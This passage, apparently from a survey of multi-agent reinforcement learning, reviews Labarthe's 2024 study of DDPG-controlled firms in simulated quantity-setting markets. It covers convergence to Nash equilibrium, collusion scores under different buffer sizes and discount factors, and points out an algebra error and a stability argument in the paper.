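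The comparison does not establish how much of MADDPG's poor results were due to the algorithm itself, because its replay buffer held only two episodes and the genetic algorithm tested many policies in each generation. Trading returns also cannot show whether the agents had reached an equilibrium with each other.

### DDPG firms in simulated markets

Simple market models are a better test of convergence because their equilibria can be calculated. Labarthe (2024), in *Strategies and Equilibria on Selected Markets*, studied firms that each use independent DDPG to choose how much to produce. MADDPG would have been unrealistic because competing firms would not train with a shared critic.

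In the main model, two firms produce q₁ and q₂, and firm 1 earns

(2.2 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ − 0.2q₁².

The first term is the market price times the quantity sold, and the second is the cost. Firm 1's best response is (2.2 − q₂)/2.4, and producing d more or less than this reduces its profit by 1.2d². At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 0.647 and earns 0.502. If the firms formed a cartel, each would produce 0.5 and earn 0.55. Their profits would be level and higher than at equilibrium, but either firm could earn 0.602 by raising its output to 0.708.

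Labarthe ran this market 107 times with firms that cared only about immediate profit (γ = 0). Total output ended within 5% of the equilibrium total of 1.294 in 79.4% of runs and within 10% in all but one, which reached the cartel outcome. The firms rarely split the total equally, but each firm's output was within about 0.1 of its best response. By the formula above, a firm would gain at most 0.012, about 2% of its profit, by switching to its best response.

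These are favourable conditions for DDPG. With γ = 0 there is no bootstrapping, so errors cannot build up from one value estimate to the next. The buffer held only 2,000 rounds, which limited outdated data. This market is also a potential game, so firms that follow exact gradients cannot circle the equilibrium. Success here is therefore weak evidence that DDPG would succeed in games like matching pennies. Even in this market, the learned policies were accurate only near the equilibrium and poor when the rival's output was unusually high or low.

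Labarthe then varied γ, the buffer size and the length of training. In the table, the collusion score is 0 if average profits equal those at the Nash equilibrium and 1 if they equal those of a cartel.

| Buffer size | Rounds | γ | Runs within 5% of equilibrium | Average total output | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60,000 | 0 | 69% | 1.313 | −0.03 |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 64% | 1.295 | 0.10 |
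| 1,000 | 90,000 | 0 | 55% | 1.273 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 0.5 | 47% | 1.266 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 90,000 | 0.5 | 57% | 1.294 | 0.08 |
| 3,000 | 90,000 | 0.5 | 59% | 1.294 | 0.12 |

The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same runs. In the third row, average output is within 2% of the equilibrium, yet the collusion score is significantly above zero. A 5% error in total output is more than a fifth of the distance to the cartel outcome, so a run can count as converged while the firms still restrict output noticeably.

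Labarthe describes the higher scores as collusion that appears only with certain combinations of buffer size, training length and learning-rate decay. When γ = 0, however, firms ignore future profits, so the threat of a price war cannot deter them from producing more. In that case, imperfect learning is a more likely explanation than collusion.

In theory, patient firms could sustain a cartel. If both return permanently to the Nash quantities after any cheating, cheating is unprofitable once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.52. Restricting output can then be an equilibrium of the repeated game, so distance from the one-round equilibrium no longer shows whether the firms have converged. An exploitability test would have to train the new firm over many rounds, so that its training includes its rival's reactions. But the collusion scores did not rise with γ (they were 0.23, −0.04 and 0.13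 at γ = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8), and Labarthe found no punishment of firms that raised output.

Calvano and colleagues found collusion and punishment in well-known earlier experiments with Q-learning. Labarthe suggests that those results depended on the algorithm and its settings, such as its very short memory, but too many design choices differ to identify the cause. According to Labarthe, Graf and colleagues (2023) studied a market where firms using DDPG set prices, and found that most runs converged after tuning and that buffer size affected only how fast they converged.

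DDPG did less well when one firm, the leader, chose its output before the other. The leader ended within 5% of Labarthe's target in only 20% of runs. The target of 0.837 appears to come from an algebra error, since the stated profit function gives 0.819. The leaders' average of 0.795 was therefore closer to the optimum than the paper's target implies, but individual runs still varied widely.

Labarthe also tested four firms in a market meant to be unstable, and at least 94% of runs still ended within 5% of the equilibrium total. The paper treats this as evidence against the theory that such markets behave chaotically. But with the costs it uses, the market is exactly on the boundary between stable and unstable. If all four firms produce 0.01 too much, each firm's best response is to produce 0.01 too little, so the error switches sign each round without growing. DDPG firms also adjust gradually.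 If each moves only a tenth of the way to its best response, the error shrinks from 0.01 to 0.008 in one round, and the market converges.
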